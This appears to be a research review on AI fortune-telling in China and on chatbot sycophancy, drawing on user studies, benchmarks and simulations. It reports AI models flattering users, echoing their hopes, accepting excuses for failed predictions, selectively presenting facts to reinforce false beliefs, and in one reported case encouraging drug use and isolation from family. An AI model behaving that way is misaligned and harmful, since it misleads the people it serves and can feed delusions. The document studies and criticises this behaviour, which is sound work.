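Lin and colleagues coded their 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and Weibo by hand and interviewed 20 users, each of whom tried a new reading during the interview. About 36% of the posts were sceptical, 28% expressed trust, and 6% rejected the readings outright.

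Ling and colleagues conducted 22 interviews. They also followed online fortune-telling communities for three weeks in March 2025 and archived 1,842 posts and other interactions. They describe their interviewees as habitual users, but only six used AI fortune-telling every week, and three had tried it just once.

The first two studies seem to differ on whether believers or doubters are more common, perhaps partly because they used different categories. Lin and colleagues had a separate category for people who were suspicious without rejecting the reading, such as one who wondered whether the model was "saying nice things on purpose". On Li and colleagues' scale, that comment could count as neutral or as mild disbelief. People can also enjoy a reading that they doubt. About 61% of the posts in Lin and colleagues' sample were positive about AI fortune-telling, more than twice the share that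 expressed trust.

Neither set of percentages describes users in general, because people choose whether to post. Someone who gets a dull or wrong reading and closes the app without posting isn't counted, and the sites show striking posts to more people. The interview participants also chose whether to take part. Lin and colleagues invited 67 people who had posted about their readings, and 7 accepted. The studies are better evidence of which reactions occur than of how common each one is.

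### Blaming the prompt

Users on Xiaohongshu often respond to a bad reading by looking for a better prompt. In one thread about predicting lottery numbers, a user complained that DeepSeek's results were vague. Another replied, "If the results are off, keep correcting and refining it." A third thought it unrealistic to ask for the exact winning numbers and recommended asking for a plan that combined several tickets. Such a plan improves the chance of winning something only because it involves buying more tickets.

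For most topics, between 10% and 25% of the posts and comments that Li and colleagues collected asked for, offered or discussed prompts. Users who reported a success often pasted the exact prompt so others could try it. Li and colleagues compare the process to debugging software.

The excuse is partly true, since the wording of a prompt does affect the answer. A detailed prompt can make a reading more like the work of a trained Bazi master. But no wording can give the model information about next week's lottery draw, and sharing the prompts that seemed to work can make worthless ones look good. Suppose 200 people each write their own prompt and use it on five yes-or-no questions about the future. If every answer is a coin toss, about six of the prompts will be right all five times:

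$$200 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 6.25$$

Those six are the ones people will ask to copy. When a copied prompt fails, the new user can assume they changed something in it or that a newer prompt is better.

### Blaming the chart

In a Bazi reading, the diviner first uses the traditional calendar to convert the date and time of birth into a chart of eight characters, and then interprets the chart. Many users reported that DeepSeek got the chart wrong. One called it useless because it "arranged my Bazi chart entirely wrong", and added that the interpretation was still misleading after they had corrected the chart. The user warned that AI readings would mislead uninformed people, but did not question Bazi.

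This resembles how the Azande blamed a packet of poison and kept their faith in poison oracles. But this excuse is much better than a broken taboo because people can check it. The calendar determines the chart, so an almanac or a dedicated Bazi program will show whether the model made a mistake. Another user, born near the boundary between two solar calendar periods, found that Google's Gemini got the chart wrong and would not correct it, while ChatGPT got it right.

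If DeepSeek often miscalculates charts, some of the readings whose accuracy people called "scary" must have been based on wrong charts. If those readings impressed people as much as readings from correct charts did, the chart can't be what made them seem accurate. None of the three studies made this comparison, though it would be easy to do.

### What professional diviners say

The diviners Li and colleagues interviewed also complained about wrong charts, but some thought AI had a deeper problem. One said that even a perfected model could replace only some entry-level diviners, because nobody becomes a master without spiritual ability. Another said the real value of human divination lies in things like "energy connection", and that AI is only a tool.

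Nobody can check this explanation the way they could check a chart, and better software would not address it. It also benefits people who charge for readings. Under posts about DeepSeek, some commenters told similar stories in which the chatbot was wrong about them and a master they then consulted was right. Li and colleagues think such comments were meant to attract customers. Comments in which human diviners advertised were also the least likely to share prompts, which would have helped readers do without a paid reading.

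Commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because some ordinary users believe the same thing. One told Li and colleagues that some people can see a person's energy field directly but AI "definitely can't". Several of Ling and colleagues' interviewees missed the ritual and mystery of a human reading. But Li and colleagues found that people who thought AI lacked spiritual energy often considered it good enough for everyday decisions.

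### Trying another model

One Xiaohongshu user wrote that they had entered the same birth details twice, got different results, and were now hesitating. Someone replied, "Try it again with GPT." Clients of human diviners do the same when they blame one diviner and take the question to another, but a second chatbot takes only seconds to consult and is usually free.

By late 2025, users were comparing DeepSeek with Gemini, ChatGPT and Doubao, another Chinese chatbot. One pasted a DeepSeek reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it. The user then gave Gemini's objections to DeepSeek, which replied that it had overlooked some points and that Gemini was right. The user concluded that Gemini had a slightly broader knowledge base, though the exchange could equally mean that DeepSeek will agree with a confident objection.

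Others checked whether several models agreed. One user found that DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini gave roughly the same forecast for their career and wealth, "so it should be accurate". But the models have probably learned about Bazi from many of the same books and websites, which may be why they agree. Their agreement is some evidence that they are applying the tradition correctly, but the tradition may still be wrong. Some people took disagreement between models as a sign that the readings were inaccurate. One reported "completely different results" from two AIs for the same birth chart and told others not to believe in it.

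### Asking again

A user who keeps asking a chatbot the same question may discover that it is unreliable or may get the answer they wanted, depending on when they stop.

Some people test a model by repeating a question. Li and colleagues quote several who were unimpressed by the results, including one who wrote, "Not accurate, three tries, three different answers." Another was encouraged when the first reading resembled what a human diviner had said, but the same prompt then produced the opposite reading. These users took the contradictions as a sign that the readings were worthless, whereas the Mambila diviners looked for a deeper meaning when their spiders gave contradictory answers.

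Other people repeat a question because they dislike the answer. A 52-year-old business owner told Ling and colleagues what he does when a reading doesn't satisfy him: "I just make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it." Another interviewee recalculates if a result seems slightly off, and a third sometimes repeats a question until the answer feels right.

Suppose a chatbot can't predict whether someone's former partner will call, and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time. If 100 people each ask three times and compare the answers, about 63 of them will see a contradiction. If another 100 people ask the same chatbot but stop at the first "yes", about 97 will get one within three tries, including about 70 who get it on the first try and never see a contradiction. The second group sees fewer contradictions only because they stop asking once they get a "yes".

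Stopping at a pleasing answer would waste evidence even if the oracle had some real insight. Imagine one that says "yes" 80% of the time when the partner is going to call and 40% of the time when he isn't. A "yes" on the first try has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so it is twice as probable if he is going to call. Now suppose the user allows up to three tries and remembers only that they got a "yes" in the end. If the tries are independent, the likelihood ratio is

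$$\frac{1-0.2^3}{1-0.6^3} = \frac{0.992}{0.784} \approx 1.27$$

With more tries it gets closer to 1, at which point the "yes" is no evidence at all.

Asking the same question repeatedly is also a limited test. If the first chatbot said "yes" 95% of the time, only about 14 of the 100 people who asked three times would see a contradiction, so it would look reliable to most of them. The Azande method of reversing the question would expose this bias, because the chatbot would say "yes" both when asked whether he will call and when asked whether he won't.

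An experiment outside fortune-telling found that seeing repeated answers to the same question can either lower or raise trust in a model. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave each of 19 people a question and showed them a single answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers. One participant, who had a logic puzzle, saw the answers disagree and thought, "okay, it has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who had a question about work-life balance, trusted the model more after seeing ten answers, because "I can always find some information that I really approve of".

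Only four people had the work-life question, and one of them noticed that the advice conflicted. Across all 19 participants, the number of answers had no statistically significant effect on trust scores, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. They were mostly graduate students, who may know more than most people about how these models work. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that people named inconsistent answers as one influence on whether they relied on ChatGPT.

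The complaints on Xiaohongshu suggest that contradictions do bother some chatbot users. It may matter whether both answers appear in the same conversation. A model can explain away a contradiction if the user points it out, but two separate chats leave the user with two confident readings and no explanation. People may also expect a computer to give the same output for the same input, as a calculator does, whereas the Azande expected witches to interfere with their oracles. However, one of Ling and colleagues' interviewees noticed that answers to follow-up questions sometimes contradicted earlier ones in the same conversation, and he considered this a fault.

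### Reinterpreting the answer

Users also reinterpret predictions. A woman interviewed by Lin and colleagues received the advice "pay attention to your kidneys" and took it as a reason to go to bed earlier. Another took general health warnings as a reminder to watch her diet. Members of the communities that Ling and colleagues followed reinterpreted predictions for each other, for example by recasting a forecast of misfortune as constructive advice.

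Going to bed earlier is sensible even for someone with healthy kidneys, so a reading taken as advice to do that can no longer be proved wrong. But these people reinterpreted their readings as soon as they got them. None of the three studies describes a user who reinterpreted a clear prediction after it had failed, as some Millerites did when the world did not end in 1844. The closest case is the tarot reader in *Interpretive Cultures* who was willing to treat a model's factual errors as part of the reading.

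Sometimes the flexibility comes from the model's answers. A lawyer told Li and colleagues about her boyfriend, who lives abroad and is unsure of the local traffic rules. He draws tarot cards and asks DeepSeek whether he has picked up a fine that day. Sometimes the answer is that he is okay, and sometimes it is that the police may have seen him but were "too lazy to ticket you". Both answers predict no fine, and on most days he doesn't get one. If he gets a fine on one day in fifty, a model that always gave one of these two answers would be right 98% of the time. The couple found DeepSeek "incredibly accurate". By her account it also correctly predicted some fines, but this is weak evidence because no one kept a record.

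### "It's just a fun activity"

Someone who says they never took a reading seriously doesn't have to explain why it was wrong. A 24-year-old interviewed by Ling and colleagues, who draws tarot cards on the Chinese fortune-telling app Cece, said, "It's just a fun activity; I don't take it too seriously." But she also recalculates when a result seems slightly off, turns to the app late at night when she is anxious, and says the overall score can affect her mood for the day.

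A user who calls a reading entertainment after it turns out wrong may be sincere. People can enjoy a horoscope, find it comforting and half believe it, and which of these they mention may depend on who is asking. A student preparing for an exam told Li and colleagues that she didn't really believe in the readings but that they made her less anxious. Li and colleagues warn that people can present AI divination as a modern technical service and then call it entertainment when someone questions its claims. The worry is plausible, but the interviews don't show anyone doing this. To show it, researchers would have to record how seriously a person took a prediction before it failed and compare that with what they said afterwards.

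### How the predictions from older oracles hold up

The table compares expectations from the study of divination with evidence from users of language models. "Supported" means that researchers have documented clear cases, not that most users behave this way.

| Expectation from the study of divination | Evidence from users of language models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People blame the procedure and keep the system | Users blame prompts and miscalculated charts but seldom Bazi itself | Supported |
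| People blame one diviner and go to another | Users switch to another model or recommend a human master | Supported |
| People fit vague answers to their own lives | Users turn general warnings into specific advice | Supported for new readings, untested for failed ones |
| People find meaning in contradictory answers | Many users take contradictions as proof that the readings are worthless | Largely contradicted |
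| People avoid questions that will soon have a clear answer | Users ask about exam scores, job offers and game draws | Contradicted |
| People report successes more often than failures | Believing comments outnumber disbelieving ones, but nobody knows how many readings were right | Untested |
| A failure barely lowers trust in the system | No study followed users from a failed prediction | Untested |
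| A failure strengthens belief | No study followed users from a failed prediction | Untested |

Li and colleagues found that complaints were mostly about the model's skill at Bazi (first row), but they searched for people who were already discussing mystical practices. Someone who concluded that Bazi was nonsense would have less reason to join that discussion.

The fourth row doesn't show that users gave up. A comment such as "three tries, three different answers" is strong evidence of what the writer thought that day, but the writer may have tried again a week later. Li and colleagues quote these comments without counting them, so we don't know what share of users repeated a question as a test.

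The table's biggest gap is in the last two rows. One Xiaohongshu user complained on April 8 that DeepSeek had predicted a job offer by April 7. We don't know whether this person stopped asking, moved to another model, or got an offer soon after and decided the reading had been nearly right. Li and colleagues gathered 25 more posts and 192 comments from later in 2025, but these show how the discussion changed, not what happened to particular people.

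### What a reading does to confidence and decisions

Lin and colleagues measured how a new reading affected people's expectations. During the interviews, 17 participants rated from 0 to 100% their confidence in an outcome, such as having a paper accepted or earning more money. They then asked a chatbot, usually DeepSeek, about the outcome and rated their confidence again.

Eleven people became more confident, one became less confident, and five did not change. Two of those five were already at 100%. Changes averaged 9.5 points in size across all 17 people. Lin and colleagues report this as the average for those who changed, but that average is 13.5 points when calculated from the individual ratings they list. A self-employed woman had the largest change, from 60% to 90% confidence in her earning potential. The person who became less confident had asked about losing weight and went from 80%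 to 60%.

The study had no comparison group who talked about their hopes for as long without getting a reading. Some of the rise could come from thinking aloud about the goal, or from sensing that the researchers expected a change. The second rating also came straight after the reading, so we can't tell how long the effect lasted. Still, nearly all the changes were upwards. A reading that makes people more hopeful could also leave them more disappointed if the prediction fails, although nobody measured that.

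The other three participants rated how likely they were to make a particular decision, such as changing jobs. Two ratings rose and one fell, each by 5 or 10 points, which is too little evidence to generalize about decisions.

In the interviews, most participants said they relied mainly on their own judgement, their finances and their families. When a reading did affect their actions, it mostly affected the timing. One person postponed entering competitions and another suspended investments. A third, who was strongly considering leaving a job, asked a chatbot about career prospects and stayed after it advised against quitting in 2025.

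Lin and colleagues conclude that readings influence when people decide more than what they decide. That summarizes these cases fairly, but it can make the effect sound smaller than it is, because another year in a job one wants to leave is a substantial consequence. The advice agreed with worries this person already had, though, so they might have stayed anyway.

Ling and colleagues' interviewees described similar but smaller effects. One spends the day hesitant about things the app has advised against, and another lets it choose a "lucky food". A third consults it after making a decision, to "reconfirm" it whenever doubts arise, but said that AI wasn't something to rely on for big decisions. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that people may understate their reliance, since few would want to tell a researcher that a chatbot had chosen their career.

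### How people react to chatbot errors in general

People who use chatbots for ordinary tasks also tolerate errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about false statements from ChatGPT. About 49% said these errors had not changed their trust, 20% said it had fallen slightly, and 31% said it had fallen a lot.

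Many who kept using ChatGPT limited what they trusted it with. One participant put their trust at 100% when it was "ok to be wrong" and at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Another had become suspicious but used it just as much. A few excused the errors by pointing out that humans make mistakes too. About 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% said they sometimes did, and 11% said they never did.

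The survey relied on people's own accounts of how their trust had changed, and it asked them only once. Some lost trust only during the survey, when they saw an example of a false answer. One wrote that the example made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Even so, the results suggest that seeing a plain factual error can do real damage to trust.

In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how users respond to different kinds of chatbot apology, people divided the blame for an error among the code, the programmer and the company. They said hallucinations were the errors most likely to make them stop using a chatbot. On Xiaohongshu, by contrast, the advice to improve the prompt puts part of the blame on the user. This may help a chatbot keep its reputation, since users who feel responsible for an error have a reason to try again.

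Errors can also end trust abruptly. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a small pilot study in which a chatbot gave people bad advice on computer security tasks. One participant got poor directions for finding a setting and then wrong advice about passwords, and said their trust was "shattered". Others followed advice they doubted, or accepted wrong advice because they didn't know the subject. Most people who ask about their own future similarly have no independent knowledge to check the answer against.

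None of this research measures trust in a chatbot before and after a known error on a personal question. The nearest experiment is Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), in which 120 people chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favourite food. Drew then made a false claim about health, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from a web page, and a third from another chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

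All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 in each of the other two groups. Several saw the correction as a sign of honesty, and one said it had reinforced their trust. An oracle that can admit a mistake may therefore have an advantage over a chicken or a deck of cards, which can't explain a wrong answer themselves.

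Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but they did not ask how much people trusted Drew before the error, and no group chatted with a Drew that made no mistake. The experiment therefore shows that trust ended up higher after one kind of correction than after the others, but not whether the error lowered it. A false claim about spinach also matters less to most people than a false prediction about their marriage. To measure how such a prediction affects trust, researchers would need to ask users how much they trust a chatbot, have it predict something in their own lives by a set date, and ask them again after that date.

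## How a model that agrees with the user changes the process

The wording of a question to a language model often reveals which answer the user wants, so the model may answer "He'll come back, won't he?" differently from "He's never coming back, is he?", although both ask about the same event. A chicken that has swallowed poison can't detect which verdict the questioner wants.

Perez and colleagues developed a method for testing whether a model sides with the user, which *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also uses. Each prompt describes the user's background and core beliefs, presents an argument, and asks which of two positions the model supports. A model that always sides with the user is sycophantic, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who asks about it.

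Garfinkel's students had to work out how a random answer could suit their situation. A user whose chatbot agrees with them has less to work out, because the answer already suits them.

### How training comes to reward agreement

Preference training relies on judgements of which of two answers is better, and people like to be agreed with. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 Americans discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one questioned them. Of the participants, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the affirming one, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

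Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. In a standard idealised form of preference training, the odds that the model gives the agreeing answer change as follows:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

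The setting $\beta$ limits how far training can move the model from where it started. At a common value of 0.1, the odds of agreement grow about 7.4-fold. A model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards, even though the raters were nearly indifferent. Real training is more complicated because raters also reward accuracy and developers can penalise flattery.

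In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, within days of releasing it. The update had made ChatGPT so flattering that a BBC headline called it "dangerously" sycophantic. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users.

Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measures sycophancy at different stages of training and, as its title suggests, disputes that preference training is the cause. For a person asking about a former partner, the cause matters less than how often the model agrees and whether the person takes that into account.

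### Three yeses from an echo

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance that her former partner will call, and hopes he will. She consults an adviser who doesn't know what she hopes. This adviser says yes 70% of the time if he is going to call and 30% of the time if he isn't, so each yes has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. She starts with odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. After three separate yeses, her odds should be

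$$1.5 \times 2.33^3 \approx 19$$

which is a probability of 0.95.

Now suppose the adviser simply echoes her hope 80% of the time and gives an independent opinion only in the other 20%. It will say yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 if he is going to call, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86 if he isn't. The likelihood ratio of each yes is only 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09, and after three yeses her odds should be

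$$1.5 \times 1.09^3 \approx 1.96$$

which is a probability of 0.66. If she takes the echo for an independent opinion, she will be 95% sure when she should be 66% sure.

The echoing adviser is also much more likely to tell her yes all three times. Among 100 women whose former partners will not call, it would say yes three times to about 64, compared with about 3 for the independent adviser.

A no from the echoing adviser is as strong evidence as a no from the independent adviser, because it can't be an echo of her hope. One no should lower her estimate from 0.60 to 0.39, and it would take ten yeses to outweigh it. This holds only if the adviser echoes hopes and never fears. A model might well answer "He's never coming back, is he?" with a sympathetic no, which would echo the user's fear.

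The 80% is made up, and the calculation assumes that each answer has a separate 80% chance of being an echo. If there is instead an 80% chance that the adviser echoes all her questions, three yeses justify a probability of only 0.62. Her questions to a chatbot may be closer to the second case, because she would probably reveal the same hope each time.

### Agreement when a reading fails

A model that agrees with the user can affect both its answers and how she responds to a wrong one. Suppose the woman's chatbot predicted a call by Friday and none came. She writes that she may have entered the wrong birth hour, and the model replies that this would explain the miss. In the earlier calculation of how to divide the blame for a miss, how much trust she should keep depended heavily on an independent check of the excuse. The model's reply looks like such a check, but it is no evidence that the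 excuse is true if the model would have accepted any excuse.

The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's study of about 38,000 real guidance conversations, which found sycophancy in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user did not. In one example, a person asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer after the person objected. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of pushback, because the automatic grader counted failing to hold a position when challenged as a sign of sycophancy, which can happen only when the user pushes back.

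A model can also produce its own excuse for a wrong prediction. It can apologise, say it overlooked something in the chart, or say the timing was off and offer a new date. DeepSeek similarly conceded that it had overlooked some points when the Xiaohongshu user showed it Gemini's objections. A user who isn't satisfied with one explanation can ask for another. Nobody has measured how often models make such excuses after a failed personal prediction, or whether users accept them.

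The table marks which parts of the process researchers have measured.

| Step | What an agreeing model can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a reading | Give the answer the question hints at | Measured for opinions, advice and quarrels, and reported by users of AI fortune-telling |
| The user offers an excuse for a miss | Accept it | Measured for pushback in general, inferred for failed predictions |
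| The model accounts for the miss | Apologise, revise the reading or move the date | Inferred, with isolated examples |
| The user decides whether to return | Make returning more appealing | Measured after agreeable conversations, inferred after a miss |

### What agreement does to a person's judgement

Several experiments on agreement concern quarrels, where people ask who was right, as they do in many oracle-style questions. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time on average.

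That figure includes reasonable disagreement with the forum as well as flattery, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had condemned the poster. On 3,027 general requests for advice, where human advisers also endorsed some actions, the models still endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more than people did.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table shows the difference agreement made on scales from 1 to 7.

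| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they knew more about the quarrel than the chatbot did. A shift of one point on a seven-point scale is still large for one conversation of eight exchanges. Approving replies also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. The share who did so was 50% after an approving reply and 75% after a disapproving one.

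Participants trusted the agreeing model more and were 13% more willing to come back with similar questions. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", even though it had only repeated their views. People trust an oracle partly because its answer seems independent of anyone's wishes, and these participants saw that independence in a model that lacked it. In the second experiment, participants who thought the adviser was more objective were also more influenced by its agreement.

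That experiment also told half the participants that the reply came from a person. This group gave the reply higher ratings for quality and trustworthiness than the group told it came from an AI. But the reply changed both groups' judgement of the dispute by about the same amount, so lower trust in AI did not protect people from its influence.

These experiments compared an agreeing model with a disapproving one, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the agreeing model making people surer and how much from the disapproving one making them doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one and found less of an effect. In their study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. But neutrality is hard to achieve.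 When Cheng, Lee and colleagues tried out neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

When someone consults a chatbot about a quarrel, its failure to object may therefore do more harm than its praise. This fits the example of the echo, where only a no gives the person much information.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, starting with 1,400 Americans and analysing data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics. Most topics were about a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory between conversations.

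People with the agreeing chatbot found the conversations more helpful and said they were more likely to act on its advice. They were more certain of their own views than people with the challenging chatbot, but not detectably more certain than people with the neutral one. They came close to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice, and their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with them.

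These differences are small, but they concern asking somebody else, which people who consult oracles have often relied on as a safeguard. In a separate experiment by the same team, with 592 people, those who had just talked to an agreeing chatbot were more likely to feel they had discussed the problem enough. A user who feels that way may not mention the reading to a friend who would have doubted it.

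In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues used the same trial to test whether a chatbot's agreement makes people ask it for more verdicts. They classified 95,405 messages from the 1,015 people who had used a chatbot. Oracle-style requests made up 5.4% of messages to the agreeing chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

Flattery can't be the explanation, because a chatbot that contradicted people had the same effect. People may be copying what the chatbot does. The researchers found that both slanted chatbots gave more oracular responses, which may have encouraged people to ask for more. People who are told they are wrong may also demand to know what they should have done.

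The difference is also small in absolute terms. The average participant sent about 94 messages, so the slanted chatbots got roughly one extra oracle-style request per person in three weeks. The gap did not widen over time. Three weeks of assigned conversations may be too short to change a habit, and the chatbots had no memory, so they could not learn what each person liked to hear.

### How often models agree too readily

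In real conversations, the rate of sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic found it in 9% of all guidance conversations with Claude in March and April 2026, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest of the nine subjects. In the relationship cases, Claude sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and sometimes helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to. The second pattern is the clearest example of oracle-style use, because the model supplied the interpretation that the user wanted.

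The figure for spirituality is the only large-scale measurement close to divination, but it rests on fewer than 1,900 conversations, only some of which can be about tarot or astrology. A Claude model graded them, and it may have had trouble distinguishing a model that flatters a believer from one that reads the cards as asked, because neither pushes back. Still, a high rate is to be expected where no outcome can contradict the answer. A question about past lives contains nothing that would show a model's agreement to be wrong, unlike a business plan, which has figures to check.

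Newer models still often flatter users in tests designed to provoke it. *FIGS* (2026) ran eight models through 390 simulated multi-turn conversations. xAI's Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of them, the lowest rate, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%, the highest. Five of the eight models were sycophantic about half the time or more. These rates are higher than Anthropic's partly because the conversations were designed to be difficult.

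*FIGS* also includes 110 conversations in which the user deserved support, to catch models that avoid flattery by being cold. Grok 4.6 failed 26.4% of these and GPT-6 Astra 0.9%, although the two were about equally sycophantic. A model can therefore disagree more and still support people who deserve it. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising.

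Models seem to agree with users more readily on personal subjects. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models on conflicts at work and in private life, and found more sycophancy in the private ones. The difference was especially clear for DeepSeek-V4 and Doubao Seed 1.8. Chinese users consult DeepSeek and Doubao, among other chatbots, about their fortunes, most often about love.

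A test result may not match what people see on their phones. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the chat apps of four companies with the programming interfaces through which researchers often test the same models. It also gives each model the same quarrel told from both sides, which is a better check than a forum's verdict. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong is siding with whoever is speaking. The second bird in a Zande consultation serves as a similar check, but there the question is reversed instead of the asker's interest.

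### Noticing the flattery

Users of AI fortune-telling often notice that it tells them what they want to hear. When Lin and colleagues had 20 people try a new reading, 17 found that the model adapted its answer to their tone and expectations. It complimented them, or described a setback and then said things would soon improve. The researchers had asked participants to think aloud and comment on the answer's shortcomings, so people may be less likely to notice this when they consult a chatbot on their own.

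Two of the 20 people welcomed or readily accepted the way the model catered to them, because it gave them confidence and hope. Two others wanted a neutral tone, which they thought would make a reading more credible. Most still regarded AI fortune-telling as harmless.

Noticing the flattery did not always stop people from acting on a reading. One of the two who welcomed it was the person who stayed in a job after a reading that matched their existing worries. Another interviewee, who was already leaning towards staying in their department, felt more justified after a reading that favoured staying. Both may have chosen well, but if they knew that the model tended to give the answers they wanted, its agreement should hardly have changed their confidence.

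People may find this correction hard to make because they don't know how large it should be. In the echo example, the woman could calculate 0.66 only because she knew the adviser echoed her 80% of the time. A user who only suspects some flattery can discount an answer by any amount, including one small enough that they still believe an answer they like.

### How an agreeing model can build up a false belief

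In the echo example, her hope is fixed. But in a long conversation, each answer can change what the user believes, and so what they say next. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated this process with users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

Each simulated user begins undecided between a true claim and a false one. In every round she states one of the claims as her opinion, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of favouring the true claim. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, inventing it if necessary. She then adjusts her belief, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

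Each report changes a simulated user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened in 100 rounds. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and when every reply was sycophantic, it happened to half of the simulated users. A chatbot that made up facts at random misled fewer of them than a sycophantic one, because its errors did not depend on the user's opinions.

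Banning falsehoods helped but did not solve the problem. When a user states the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a fact that supports it 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can choose between two facts, and the chance that at least one supports her is

$$1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$$

Most of the true facts she hears will then support the wrong conclusion. Tarot readings are even more flexible, because a card's traditional meanings usually include one that suits the question.

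Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and try to estimate how sycophantic it is. Far fewer of these users were misled. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still misled more often than users of an impartial chatbot, but the rate fell when flattery was frequent enough to detect easily. A sycophantic chatbot restricted to true facts misled these users more than one that made things up, probably because selecting facts is harder to detect than inventing them.

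The title's "Even in Ideal Bayesians" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The users who often went wrong reasoned correctly, but from the false assumption that the chatbot was impartial. If a user starts undecided and has an accurate picture of how chatbots behave, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to about 1%, averaged over the kinds of chatbot she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues correctly reply that even a very low rate adds up across a billion users.

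The simulated users also never talk to anybody else, and nothing ever happens that could prove them wrong. If the false claim were that a former partner will call by Friday, the lack of a call would interrupt the process. The simulation is a better model of beliefs that can't be checked by waiting, such as those about past lives or a cosmic mission.

### Reports of delusions

Journalists and support groups have described people who came to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He came to suspect the chatbot was flattering him, but he still held the belief.

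By late 2025 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of people becoming delusional while using chatbots. Press reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. These counts show that such cases occur, but not how often. Nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many of these people would have become delusional anyway. More than a billion people use AI, so some will develop psychosis while using a chatbot by coincidence.

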